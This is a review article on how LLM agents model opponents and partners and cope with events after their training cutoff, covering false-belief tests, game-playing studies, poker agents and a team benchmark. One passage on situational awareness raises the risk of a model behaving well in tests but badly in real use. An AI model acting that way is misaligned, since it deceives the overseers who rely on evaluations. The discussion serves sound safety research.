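# Why LLM agents struggle to model other actors and to keep up with events after training

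## What an agent needs to know about others and about the present

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose actions one at a time. The model selects an action, such as a web search, a message to a colleague, or a move in a game. Other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next action.

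Much of what an agent needs to know about other actors and the world can change. A negotiating partner may stop cooperating, a rival may learn the agent's habits and start to exploit them, or a law may change months after the model's training ended. Researchers have tested how well LLM agents cope with such changes in games, simulated teams and live use, and have found failures that a lack of ability doesn't fully explain. An agent may predict a partner's behavior correctly but not act on the prediction, or use a news report well when given one but never search for it. Newer models have also overcome many of the earlier failures, so every result depends on which model was tested and when.

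### What the weights hold and what the context supplies

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that assembles the text the model reads, calls the tools, tracks the task's progress, and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task ends.

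Such an agent draws on two stores of information, the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they hold what the model learned, such as grammar, Python, the rules of poker and roughly how people behave when they feel cheated. They normally stay the same while the agent works. The context is the text the model receives as input when it answers, including its instructions, the history of the task so far and any documents the harness has added. If the harness leaves round 12 of a game out of the context, the model chooses its next move without any information about that round.

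A model can usually use a fact more easily when the fact is in its context than when it is only in its weights. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) showed how wide this gap could be in the models of the time. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which means they trained it further on a small, chosen set of examples. The examples were short descriptions of invented chatbots, including one stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and another stating that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then asked the model how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. This is trivial if the prompt includes an instruction to use German. Without one, the model had to recall both facts from its weights and act on them, and after ordinary fine-tuning it failed. It began to succeed only when the researchers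 added rewordings of each description, 300 in the main set-up, and even then it only partly succeeded when it had to combine two facts.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. The cutoff comes before the model's release, so a model is already behind on the day it comes out. The company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of the training data. For Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026. According to the same page, Anthropic will not retire the model before September 2027, so people may well be using it when its knowledge is about fifteen months old. Training data also holds relatively little about the last months before it ends, because people go on writing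 about an event for years. Anthropic uses the term "reliable knowledge cutoff" for the date up to which a model's knowledge is fullest and most dependable.

A developer can fill part of this gap by writing recent facts into the prompt. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a weblog, quoted a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, the standing instructions that open each conversation. According to the passage, Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. These events came after the training data ended, and the prompt includes the sentence "Claude knows about them only from this notice". It also instructs the model to check for newer information whenever it can search. Anthropic puts such notices into its own apps, but according to its *System prompts*, they don't apply to the programming interface through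 which outside developers build agents. A model used through that interface starts with only its weights and what the developer supplies, so it has to guess today's date if nobody provides it.

The general remedy for outdated knowledge is retrieval, in which the agent runs a search and the harness adds the results to the context. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the model retains what it learned in training. When that conflicts with the search results, its answer can follow either. Retrieval also doesn't help if nothing prompts the agent to search.

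### Other minds, and one's own situation

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends. Opponent modelling is the narrower, more practical task of predicting another actor's next action from its past behaviour, whether that actor is a rival or a partner. It doesn't always require theory of mind. Someone who has seen a colleague order tea forty days in a row can predict the next order without knowing why the colleague chooses tea.

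Predicting an opponent from its past choices is harder when the opponent is doing the same. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty in levels. A player who tallies an opponent's past choices forms a first-order belief. A player who assumes the opponent is keeping a similar tally, and allows for its reaction, forms a second-order belief, and higher orders follow the same pattern. A player can predict well and still play badly, so some researchers distinguish literal theory of mind (correctly predicting what another agent believes or will do) from functional theory of mind (choosing one's own actions well in response).

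Situational awareness, broadly, is an agent's correct understanding of its present circumstances, including the date, recent events, who is involved and whether its actions have real effects. *AI Awareness* (2025) traces the idea to cognitive science, where it means a loop of perceiving a situation, understanding it and predicting what comes next. AI safety writers often use the term more narrowly. Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and connects this knowledge to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an actor who wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that a man with his name needs daily medication. He won't look for the pills until he realises that he may be that man.

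The narrow sense matters to safety because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in tests and badly in real use. This risk arises when a model understands its situation fairly well, whereas an agent that mistakes a live computer system for an exercise lacks situational awareness under either definition.

### Four steps, and an actor who switches

To keep up with a change, an agent has to notice that something may have changed, obtain evidence about it, revise its picture of the actor or the world, and act on the revision. Failures at these four steps look similar from outside, because in each case the agent does the wrong thing, but they need very different remedies. A search tool doesn't help an agent that never suspects its information is old. If an agent reads search results and carries on as before, improving the results won't help either. The agents in the nine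 cases that follow fail at different steps, and sometimes succeed.

A small example shows why even the revising is hard. Researchers call an actor non-stationary when its behaviour follows different rules at different times. Suppose an actor chooses option 1 in 80% of rounds 1 to 20, and in 20% of rounds from then on. An agent has to predict each choice and has only the history to go on. The obvious method is to average over all past rounds. By the end of round 30 the actor has chosen option 1 an expected 16 + 2 = 18 times, so the average still reads 60%, although the true rate has been 20% for ten rounds. The average reaches 50% after *n* rounds of the new behaviour, where

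(16 + 0.2*n*) / (20 + *n*) = 0.5, which gives *n* = 20.

The agent therefore typically keeps betting on option 1 for twenty rounds. It can expect to be right in about 4 of them, while an agent that noticed the switch immediately would be right in about 16. An average over only the last 10 rounds drops old results sooner and reaches 50% after 5 rounds.

| Rounds since the switch | Expected average, all rounds | Expected average, last 10 rounds |
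|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 68% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 50% | 20% |

A shorter memory also makes the agent's estimate noisier. While the actor's true rate is still 80%, a ten-round average falls to 50% or below by chance about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a twenty-round average. An agent with a short memory will therefore sometimes give up on a partner who hasn't changed.

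Changing the length of the window only moves the agent along this trade-off, but other knowledge can help it avoid the trade-off. If the agent learns that the actor received new instructions before round 21, it can discard the earlier rounds immediately. Understanding beliefs and intentions would add roughly this ability to counting. The example is also easier in one respect, because the agent gets new evidence every round without having to look for it. An agent that relies on a repealed law gets no such evidence unless it looks.

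### The false-belief stories of 2023

The best-known early evidence on how language models reason about other minds came from short stories that psychologists use with children. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, and the model has to say what she believes the bag contains. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box, and the model has to say where John will look when he comes home. The correct answers are chocolate and the basket, because they depend on what each character falsely believes rather than on the facts.

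Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such tasks to a series of models. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of them. GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90%, the level of seven-year-olds, and GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of improving language skills.

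The first draft of that work appeared in February 2023, and Ullman (2023) replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which altered details in ways that should have changed the answers. GPT-3.5 still completed the sentence about Sam's belief with "chocolate" at a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, after Mark himself had moved it out of the basket, the model answered that it was in the basket, at 99%. A second wording of the transparent-bag question did favour popcorn, at 58%. But Ullman argued that a few failures of this kind should outweigh a high average. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised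 answers.

Kosinski (2023) responded to some of this criticism in a revised version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. It added control stories in which the character has no reason to be wrong (for example, Sam looks into the bag first), and counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 of its prompts correctly. GPT-3.5 dropped to 20%, and GPT-4 to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. The stricter scoring may explain some of the drop, since a model that answered each prompt correctly 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would solve fewer than one task in five. GPT-4's 75% is hard to attribute to memorised stories alone, because a research assistant wrote the scenarios for the study. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) called for the precautions that are standard in animal research,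 especially tests that rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations.

Newer models do better on such tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on Ullman's principles and tested models that reason step by step before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude. The models passed most of the stories, but none got full marks on the moved-object story with transparent containers, and all of them scored zero when the object was placed *on* a container instead of *in* it. De Haan and colleagues suspect that one has to picture the scene to see why the change matters. They may be right, but there were only two stories of each kind. Claude's reasoning on one of them also described the story as "a classic false belief task" and then gave the standard answer, which fits Ullman's suspicion at least as well.

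*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) offers some evidence of what happens inside a model when it gets such a story right. The study, mainly of the mid-sized open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, found a group of attention heads (components that carry information from one place in a text to another) that respond when a representation no longer matches the world. Largely the same heads responded whether the representation was a person's belief, an old photograph or a copied variable in Python code. Spotting an out-of-date record is a real and useful ability, but it requires less than reasoning about a person, and the experiments leave open whether the model also does some of that reasoning.

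### Stories that don't answer back

Even a perfect score on these stories wouldn't show that a model can adapt to someone who responds to it. The model's guess that John will look in the basket doesn't change where he looks. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) contrasts a fixed belief question, which holds the evidence constant, with repeated interaction, where each action changes what the agent will see next and an opponent who is predicting the agent can adapt in turn. A story also lets the model skip most of the four steps, because all the evidence arrives in one paragraph, the question makes clear that somebody's belief is at issue, and the answer has no consequences.

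Sohail and colleagues tested LLMs as players in games. In one, the LLM played an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that anticipated the employee's reactions. In runs from August to October 2025, GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at three different depths, GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to each and outperformed the humans, which is evidence against the view that the models are incapable of modeling other players.

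However, higher earnings do not always mean that an agent is better at modeling its opponent. When the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Across all the groups in that game, including human players, those that switched their choice more often tended to earn more. Xie and colleagues explain more generally that a player can do well by exploiting how often an opponent picks each action, or which moves have worked, without inferring anything about what the opponent believes.

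## Hide-and-seek against opponents that learn

In a false-belief story, the researcher knows what each character believes, but a live opponent's beliefs are normally hidden from both the researcher and the player. Xie and colleagues addressed this in October 2026 by having language models play against programs that hold explicit beliefs and update them after every round. Because the simulator records those beliefs, the researchers could check separately whether a model played well, whether it predicted the opponent's next action, and whether it could report what the opponent expected.

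### The game and its opponents

In each round, two players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker gets +1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. Each condition ran for 20 matches of 50 rounds, so a match score lies between −50 and +50. A player who tosses a coin every round has an expected score of 0 against any opponent. The model received the rules, its role and the full record of past rounds, but no information about what kind of opponent it faced.

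Three of the opponents follow simple rules. One chooses at random with a fixed bias, one gradually comes to favour whichever action has worked better, and one repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss (win-stay/lose-shift). The other three, ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, are named after theory of mind, and the number is the depth at which each reasons about the other player.

Suppose the opponent is the hider. ToM0 learns only how often the seeker chooses each action, so if the seeker has mostly chosen 1, ToM0 expects another 1 and hides at 0. ToM1 assumes the seeker is learning about it in the same way, so if ToM1 has mostly hidden at 0 lately, it expects the seeker to look there and hides at 1. ToM2 assumes the seeker could be either ToM0 or ToM1, and estimates which one it faces and what that seeker has learned so far. The amount of information carried from round to round grows quickly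 with depth, from 2 numbers for ToM0 to 13 for ToM1 and 37 for ToM2.

Two quantities matter for the scoring. The opponent's belief, *b*, is the probability it assigns to the model choosing 1. Its action probability, *q*, is the probability that it will choose 1 itself. A player who models the opponent would go through these steps:

past rounds → forecast of *q* → best response for the role → action → payoff

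The best response is easy to work out. A seeker should choose 1 if the forecast is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below, and a hider should do the reverse.

Because the choice is so simple, a good score also doesn't prove understanding. Suppose *q* is 0.90. A seeker with a perfect forecast chooses 1 and can expect 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × (−1) = 0.8 points. A seeker who forecasts 0.55 also chooses 1 and can expect the same 0.8, although the squared error of that forecast is (0.90 − 0.55)² = 0.1225, not much better than the 0.16 from always forecasting 0.5. Conversely, if *q* is 0.55 and the forecast is 0.45, the squared error is only 0.01, but the seeker picks the wrong action and can expect to lose 0.1 points.

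### Live matches

Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen2.5 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released in 2024 in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Against ToM2, the 3-billion version scored −4.9 per match as seeker and −11.1 as hider, and the 72-billion version scored −13.0 and −16.1. A score of −13.0 means the model chose correctly in 37% of rounds. Random guessing would break even, so the model's choices must have been predictable, and ToM2 is built to exploit predictable players. Yet the same model was excellent at spotting a simple habit. In one condition against win-stay/lose-shift, it scored 48 out of a possible 50 in every match.

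More reasoning didn't clearly help either. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, chose correctly as hider against ToM2 in 48.4%, 47.0% and 47.7% of rounds at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

Another experiment used a structured answer format, in which the model has to name the opponent's strategy, predict its next action and state the best reply before acting. Against ToM2, the format raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 9.0 points as hider (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1) and by 1.7 points as seeker, though the seeker gain could easily be chance. Against win-stay/lose-shift, it lowered the score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider. The hider figure is hard to interpret because the prompt in those runs contained a confusing instruction about who was hiding.

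Records from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 suggest one way the format can go wrong. In 1,000 decisions as seeker, the model stated a best reply that fitted its own prediction only 394 times. It would predict that the opponent was about to choose 1 and then give 0 as the best reply, although a seeker needs to match the opponent's choice. As hider, it got this step right 959 times. It seems to have avoided the predicted action in both roles, which is correct only for a hider. The final action always followed the stated reply, so the error in the written reasoning came in the step from prediction to reply.

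Fine-tuning brought larger gains. Xie and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 9,600 decisions from recorded matches, labelling each with the action that would have won the round. Against ToM2, its seeker score rose from −13.5 to +2.3 and its hider score rose from −14.4 to −1.2, both about what a coin toss would score. The model was no longer being exploited, but it had not learned to exploit ToM2 much. In new matches against GPT-5.4, the trained model scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

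A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying correct ones, also did much better against an opponent that follows a habit than against one that learns. As seeker, it scored +38.3 against win-stay/lose-shift but only +1.0 against ToM2.

Newer models also exploit an opponent's habits more easily than they beat an opponent that learns. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots and compared them with 411 people who had played the same bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than the people did, mainly because they found the bots' patterns sooner. But against the two hardest of the bots that tracked the player's habits, these models did only slightly better than random play, and the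 people did worse than random.

Wang and colleagues then used an automated search for short programs that could predict each player's choices. The program that best fitted people tallied how often the opponent made each move. The best-fitting programs for the stronger models kept a richer record, with separate tallies depending on what had happened in the previous round. None of the programs represented the opponent as modelling the player in return. The programs only describe the data, and the models may work quite differently inside, but such strategies would explain why adaptive bots are hard to beat.

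In the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Sohail and colleagues, however, GPT-5 scored higher the more deeply its opponent reasoned, while human players scored slightly lower. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, whereas Xie and colleagues switched reasoning off for GPT-5.4's live matches, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The studies also used different games and opponent algorithms.

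### Forecasting with and without a description

Better play did not mean better predictions. On six recorded matches, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to play with the structured format forecast *q* with a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 0.5. Six matches is a small sample, but the gap is wide.

The researchers therefore trained a separate copy of the model on the forecasts. It received the match history and a description of the opponent, which gave the opponent's type, its parameter settings, the quantities it tracks and their starting values. The description left out the opponent's current beliefs and the equations for updating them. On 60 matches the model had not seen, training cut the error from 0.081 to 0.0099, far below the 0.059 of a constant guess. A small model can evidently learn to predict these opponents when it is told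 which one it faces.

A deployed agent rarely gets such a description. When the researchers removed it and used a new set of matches, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052, and the typical miss grew from about 11 percentage points to about 23.

Some of that loss might have come from the unfamiliar prompt, because the model had never seen a training example without a description. To test this, the researchers continued training two copies of the model on the same matches for the same number of updates. One copy always got the description, and the other got it in half of the examples.

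| Description in training | Error with description | Error from history alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.0092 | 0.0493 |
| Half the time | 0.0088 | 0.0337 |

The mixed training reduced the error in forecasts made from history alone by 32%, closing about two fifths of the gap between the two columns, and did not measurably worsen forecasts when the description was present. The gains came on ToM1 and ToM2, while forecasts for ToM0, the simplest learner, got worse. Even then, forecasts for ToM2 were not clearly better than a constant guess. The researchers did only one training run of each kind and have not yet tested whether the better forecasts lead to better play.

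### Beliefs supplied and beliefs inferred

Xie and colleagues used recorded ten-round matches to test whether a much stronger model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning on, has the same difficulty.

They first gave the model the opponent's exact update rules and had it track the opponent's state by itself. Its value for *q* was within 0.001 of the true one in 52 of 54 decisions, so the arithmetic is not the obstacle.

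They then withheld the rules and the opponent's identity. Over 24 matches, GPT-5.4 reported what it thought the opponent believed and forecast the opponent's action. Its belief reports had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Its forecasts had an error of 0.059 when it had to report a belief and 0.064 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

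The central experiment tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six matches. When the prompt contained the model's own estimate of the opponent's belief, the model chose the best action in 36 decisions (66.7%). When the prompt instead contained the true belief from the simulator, the model chose the best action in 52 (96.3%).

The content of the belief mattered, not just the presence of a number in the prompt. When the researchers supplied beliefs from other matches, the model chose much worse than with the true beliefs and somewhat worse than with its own estimates. Its estimates must therefore have contained some useful information.

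However, knowing the hider's true belief gives the seeker most of the answer. If a hider expects the seeker to choose 1, it will probably choose 0, so the seeker should choose 0. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule like this would be enough. The experiment does show that GPT-5.4 can get from the opponent's belief to a good action, and that its main difficulty is working out the belief from the history, so the weakness here was in literal rather than functional theory of mind.

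A player can do worse than a constant guess of 0.5 simply by being overconfident, because the opponents' true beliefs were typically within about 11 percentage points of 0.5. If the true belief is 0.60 and the model reports 0.75, the report is on the correct side of 0.5, but its squared error is 0.0225, against 0.01 for the constant guess. The 66.7% is better evidence of a real weakness, because choosing the best action depends mostly on knowing which side of 0.5 the belief is on, and random choice would have scored 50%.

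The histories covered at most nine past rounds, but they contained more information than GPT-5.4 used. A predictor trained on other matches involving the same opponents, and given the same history as GPT-5.4, predicted the opponent's action with an error of 0.019, compared with GPT-5.4's 0.059. The predictor had an advantage, because GPT-5.4 was facing these opponents for the first time. With so few rounds to learn from, a person would probably struggle too, but the study had no human players.

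The study as a whole is also limited to one game with two actions, in which crude strategies and belief-based ones often lead to the same choice. Its most striking result comes from six matches, in which the model's choices had no effect on what the opponent did next. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4, and a newer model might do better at the inference.

A second study, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), places the weak point at a different step, acting on beliefs about the opponent. It tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in several games. It also used probes, which are simple statistical models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. In repeated two-action games, the probes recovered the opponent's strategy more accurately than the models could state it when asked. Choosing the best response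 to this decoded belief would have given a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play was only about a third of the way from random to optimal. Part of the reason was that the models favoured whichever action was labelled "A". Adding the decoded belief to the prompt did not reliably raise their payoffs, whereas supplying true beliefs helped GPT-5.4 a great deal.

Differences between the experiments help reconcile the two findings. The opponents in these two-action games never changed their strategy, so estimating it took little more than counting, and the harder part was using the estimate to choose an action. The models in the main experiments were also smaller than GPT-5.4 and had to answer with a single letter. When Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in two-action games but reopened in three-action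 games. These results agree with the hide-and-seek result, but they also suggest that two-action games make the final steps look easier than they would be in other settings.

The probes by Sobotka and colleagues raise another doubt about the hide-and-seek study. If a model's internal activity can contain a better estimate than its written answers, GPT-5.4's written belief reports may be less accurate than its internal estimates. Outside researchers can't check this because OpenAI doesn't give them access to the model's internal activity. The probes also showed that the open models' internal estimates changed by about the right amount after each early round, but by too little in later ones. That would be a serious weakness against an opponent who switches strategy late in a game.

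### Poker agents with a notebook

An obvious remedy for weak inference is to let the agent keep notes. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, April 2026), a poker study, reported that notes were decisive. Three agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played Texas Hold'em in 20 sessions of 100 hands each. In half of the sessions, every agent could keep a file of notes between hands. The agents also received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

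The researchers graded the notes on a scale from 0 to 5. A note with nothing specific about an opponent scored 0, a label such as "aggressive player" scored 2, a conditional prediction scored 3, and a note about what the opponent thought of the agent scored 5. Agents with memory typically wrote labels within the first seven hands and conditional predictions by hands 8 to 15, and many scored 5 by hand 20. Agents without memory stayed at 0 in every session. Poker advice made almost no difference to the scores. Bluffs based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold occurred in 18.2% of hands with memory and advice, in 11.6% with memory alone, and never without memory. Ordinary bluffs occurred in all four conditions.

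Lin and Hou's conclusion that memory is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of behaviour is stronger than their design supports. The grades came from snapshots of the agents' memory, and the agents without memory were forbidden to create any files. An agent in that condition might have reasoned about its opponents on every hand and still scored 0, because it had nowhere to write the reasoning down. Lin and Hou mention the difference in instructions as a limitation, but it seems to undermine the main result more than they acknowledge. The agents without poker advice were also told to track their opponents, so their notes were not entirely spontaneous.

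The study included one check on whether the notes were true. Across 56 labels that agents had given their opponents, the opponent's play differed from the table average in the stated direction 55.4% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. Agents did write more emphatic descriptions of opponents whose play was more unusual, which is some sign of real tracking. All three players were copies of the same model, so there may have been few stable differences to find.

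The hide-and-seek study included its own small test of memory. On six ten-round matches, GPT-5.4 made forecasts either from the history alone or from the history plus its own earlier reports. The differences were mixed and too small to support any general claim.

One likely reason for the contrast is that notes could add more in poker than in hide-and-seek. A ten-round match of hide-and-seek is a list of twenty digits, and the model saw all of it every time. Its earlier reports added only its own guesses, and a wrong guess could mislead it again in the next round. A hundred hands of poker produce a long, messy record of bets, folds and partly hidden cards. A note such as "folds to aggression on the turn" condenses many of those events into something the agent can use quickly. This explanation is only partly satisfying, since Lin and Hou write that the agents without memory had equivalent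 information about the game in their context. If so, the benefit came from condensing the record, not from having access to it.

The larger reason is that the poker grades measure how sophisticated an agent's written description of an opponent is, while the hide-and-seek scores measure how close a forecast is to a known true value. A confident, elaborate description can reach the top poker level even if it is wrong. Only the check of the 56 labels is comparable to the hide-and-seek scores, and its result is just as discouraging as GPT-5.4's belief reports.

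The poker study also could not show whether notes help an agent win, because everyone at a table had the same kind of memory and one player's winnings are another's losses. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) came closer to testing this. It compared sessions in which a model started with notes from an earlier tournament with sessions in which it started with an empty notebook, using the same random seeds. Players began each session with 1,000 chips. With the old notes, GPT-5.4 did about 115 chips per session better, while Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, did about 109 worse and Claude Opus 4.6 about 43 worse. With ten pairs of sessions per model, none of these differences was statistically significant. Singla and colleagues suggest that Kimi K2 relied too much on its old notes and reacted too little to the current game. That is a guess, but relying too much on old notes is a real danger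 when an opponent changes.

The cleanest next step would be a condition Lin and Hou propose, in which agents have to reflect on their opponents after each hand but can't keep what they write. If those agents still played differently against different opponents, the difference would come from the reflection, and the notebook would mainly make that reflection visible.

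## Team tasks in which partners know different things

*Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal from functional theory of mind because of an odd result in rock-paper-scissors. The models faced opponents that played the same move for 100 rounds in a row. Several open models correctly predicted that an opponent would play rock again, but kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often instead of playing paper.

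The researchers measured literal theory of mind by the share of correct predictions. For functional theory of mind they used regret, the points a player misses compared with the best possible play:

average regret = (1/*T*) × Σ (best available reward − reward received), summed over *T* rounds

A win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so always answering rock with paper gives a regret of 0, and choosing at random gives a regret of 1. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted 96.8% of moves correctly but had a regret of 0.971. Playing the best reply to its own predictions would have cut its regret to 0.048. The best language model in this test, Mixtral, had a regret of 0.542, while a small program that learned by trial and error had a regret of 0.083.

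Putting a prediction of the opponent's move in the prompt helped only partly. When the researchers posed each move to Mixtral as a question, its regret was 0.881. Adding its own prediction to the prompt cut this to 0.643, still high given that 92% of those predictions were correct. Riemer and colleagues then told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, the opponent's actual next move. Its regret fell from 0.444 to 0.238, and to 0.153 when they also emphasized getting the most points, which was still worse than the small program. The prompts used neutral letters for the moves, so the model had to look up in a table which letter beat which, and the table seems to have caused much of the trouble. When the researchers removed the table and left the record of past rounds, regret fell to 0.103. When they kept the table and removed the record, regret rose to 1.275, worse than random play. In these tests, the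 hard part was working out the best reply, which has little to do with understanding another agent.

The models' literal ability was also less reliable than it looked. Mixtral predicted 96.7% of moves when it only had to continue the text of the game, which is very easy when the opponent always makes the same move. Its accuracy fell to 59.6% when the researchers asked it to predict the move, and to 33.5%, about chance, when it also had to reason step by step.

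The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested did not have this problem in rock-paper-scissors, where they exploited predictable opponents better than people did. The distinction between holding a belief and acting well on it is still useful, and researchers have since applied it to teamwork, where acting well can mean choosing whom to tell, what to say and when.

### A house full of private facts

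*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that puts two to four agents in a simulated 3D house. They have to leave the house in a certain state, for example with a bowl on a particular table and a cabinet open. All of them get the same general description of the task, and each also gets private facts, such as which cabinet is the right one or which rooms it can't enter. An agent sees only its own surroundings and can send only a few messages. In 57% of the tasks, it can message only certain partners. Half of the tasks also give agents private goals.

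An AI coding agent writes the tasks. It starts with a formal goal, then writes a vague public description and distributes the details among the agents as private facts. These facts can specify targets and restrictions, but not how the agents should share what they know. Software checks the goal, and two language models grade the draft. Finally, agents try the task with all the private facts made public. If they still fail, the system rejects the task because it is too hard for reasons unrelated to the agents' different knowledge.

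A task is solved if the house ends up in the required physical state. The belief questions come from another part of the task's formal goal, which specifies what the agents should know. If φ means "the bowl is on the table", then K_B(φ) means that agent B knows this, either from seeing it or from being told by a partner. K_A(K_B(φ)) means that agent A knows that B knows it. At the end of an episode, A might be asked to predict what B would report about the bowl, and it can answer that it doesn't know. Each model therefore gets two scores from the same episode, one for the physical task and one for its answers about its partners.

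Every model attempted each task three times. The strictest measure, Pass^3, counts a task only if all three attempts succeed, because Juneja and colleagues regard one success in three as luck. On the hard set, none of the seven models solved any task in all three attempts, though on average they succeeded on the belief questions in 45.0% of attempts. Google's Gemini Pro did best on the questions, succeeding in 63.3% of attempts and in all three attempts on 37.5% of tasks. OpenAI's o3 came next, with 52.5% and 25.0%. DeepSeek-v3.2, a Chinese open model, was best at solving the hard tasks but succeeded in only 8.3% of attempts.

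The picture is different on the standard set. These are the average success rates per attempt for the four models that completed all their runs:

| Model | Standard set, solving tasks | Standard set, belief questions | Hard set, solving tasks | Hard set, belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
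| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

### The picture frame and the wrong cabinet

In one failed task, three agents have to put a picture frame on the right cabinet, among other jobs, and each can send only a message or two. Agent A knows that the right cabinet is number 43, in the kitchen, but can't enter the kitchen. Agent B knows that the frame is on a stool in the closet, but can't enter the closet. Agent C has no private information about the cabinet or the frame, but can enter both rooms. The solution is for A and B to tell C what they know.

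Agent A spends the first four turns looking for objects and moving between rooms. On turn 5, B guesses where the frame belongs and asks C to fetch it and put it on cabinet 40. C gets the frame from the closet and puts it on cabinet 40 on turn 10. Meanwhile, A opens a chest of drawers. On turn 13, B announces that all goals are complete. A doesn't ask C to move the frame to cabinet 43 until turn 16, when the episode is nearly over.

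Juneja and colleagues conclude that A failed to foresee that B would guess. That is a reasonable reading, but A may simply have put its own chores first. The task would have succeeded if A had followed a standing rule to begin by sharing any target that only it knew, and A could have followed that rule without reasoning about B's beliefs.

### What the 0.0% can and can't show

Pass^3 makes a low success rate look like a complete inability. If an agent succeeds in 6.7% of attempts, and its chances are the same on every task, it will succeed three times in a row on about 0.03% of tasks. The reported percentages correspond to 40 tasks in each set, not the full benchmark's 150, so such an agent would almost certainly score zero. Gemini Pro's eight successes on the hard set were on eight different tasks. Comparing averages is fairer and still shows a wide gap, with about 5% for solving hard tasks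 and 45% for answering questions about them.

Some of that gap comes from how the tasks were chosen. A task was accepted into the benchmark only if the model used for the check failed it under normal conditions and solved it with all secrets public. For the hard set, 90% of the examples given to the task-writing agent were tasks that current models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. The belief questions didn't go through a similar filter, and scores on them rose as the tasks got harder. The hard set is therefore good for studying failures, but not for estimating how often agents fail in ordinary teamwork. On the standard set, both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering the belief questions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models generally know what their partners believe but can't use that knowledge.

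The researchers also read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, an agent didn't share a fact that a partner needed, as in the picture-frame task. In eight, an agent acted without making sure that the right partner knew. But partners' knowledge doesn't count towards solving a task, so this lapse can't always explain the failure. In one example, an agent opened a fridge, as required, and never mentioned it. Near the end it was still telling its partners that they needed to find a bottle, which may well be why the attempt failed.

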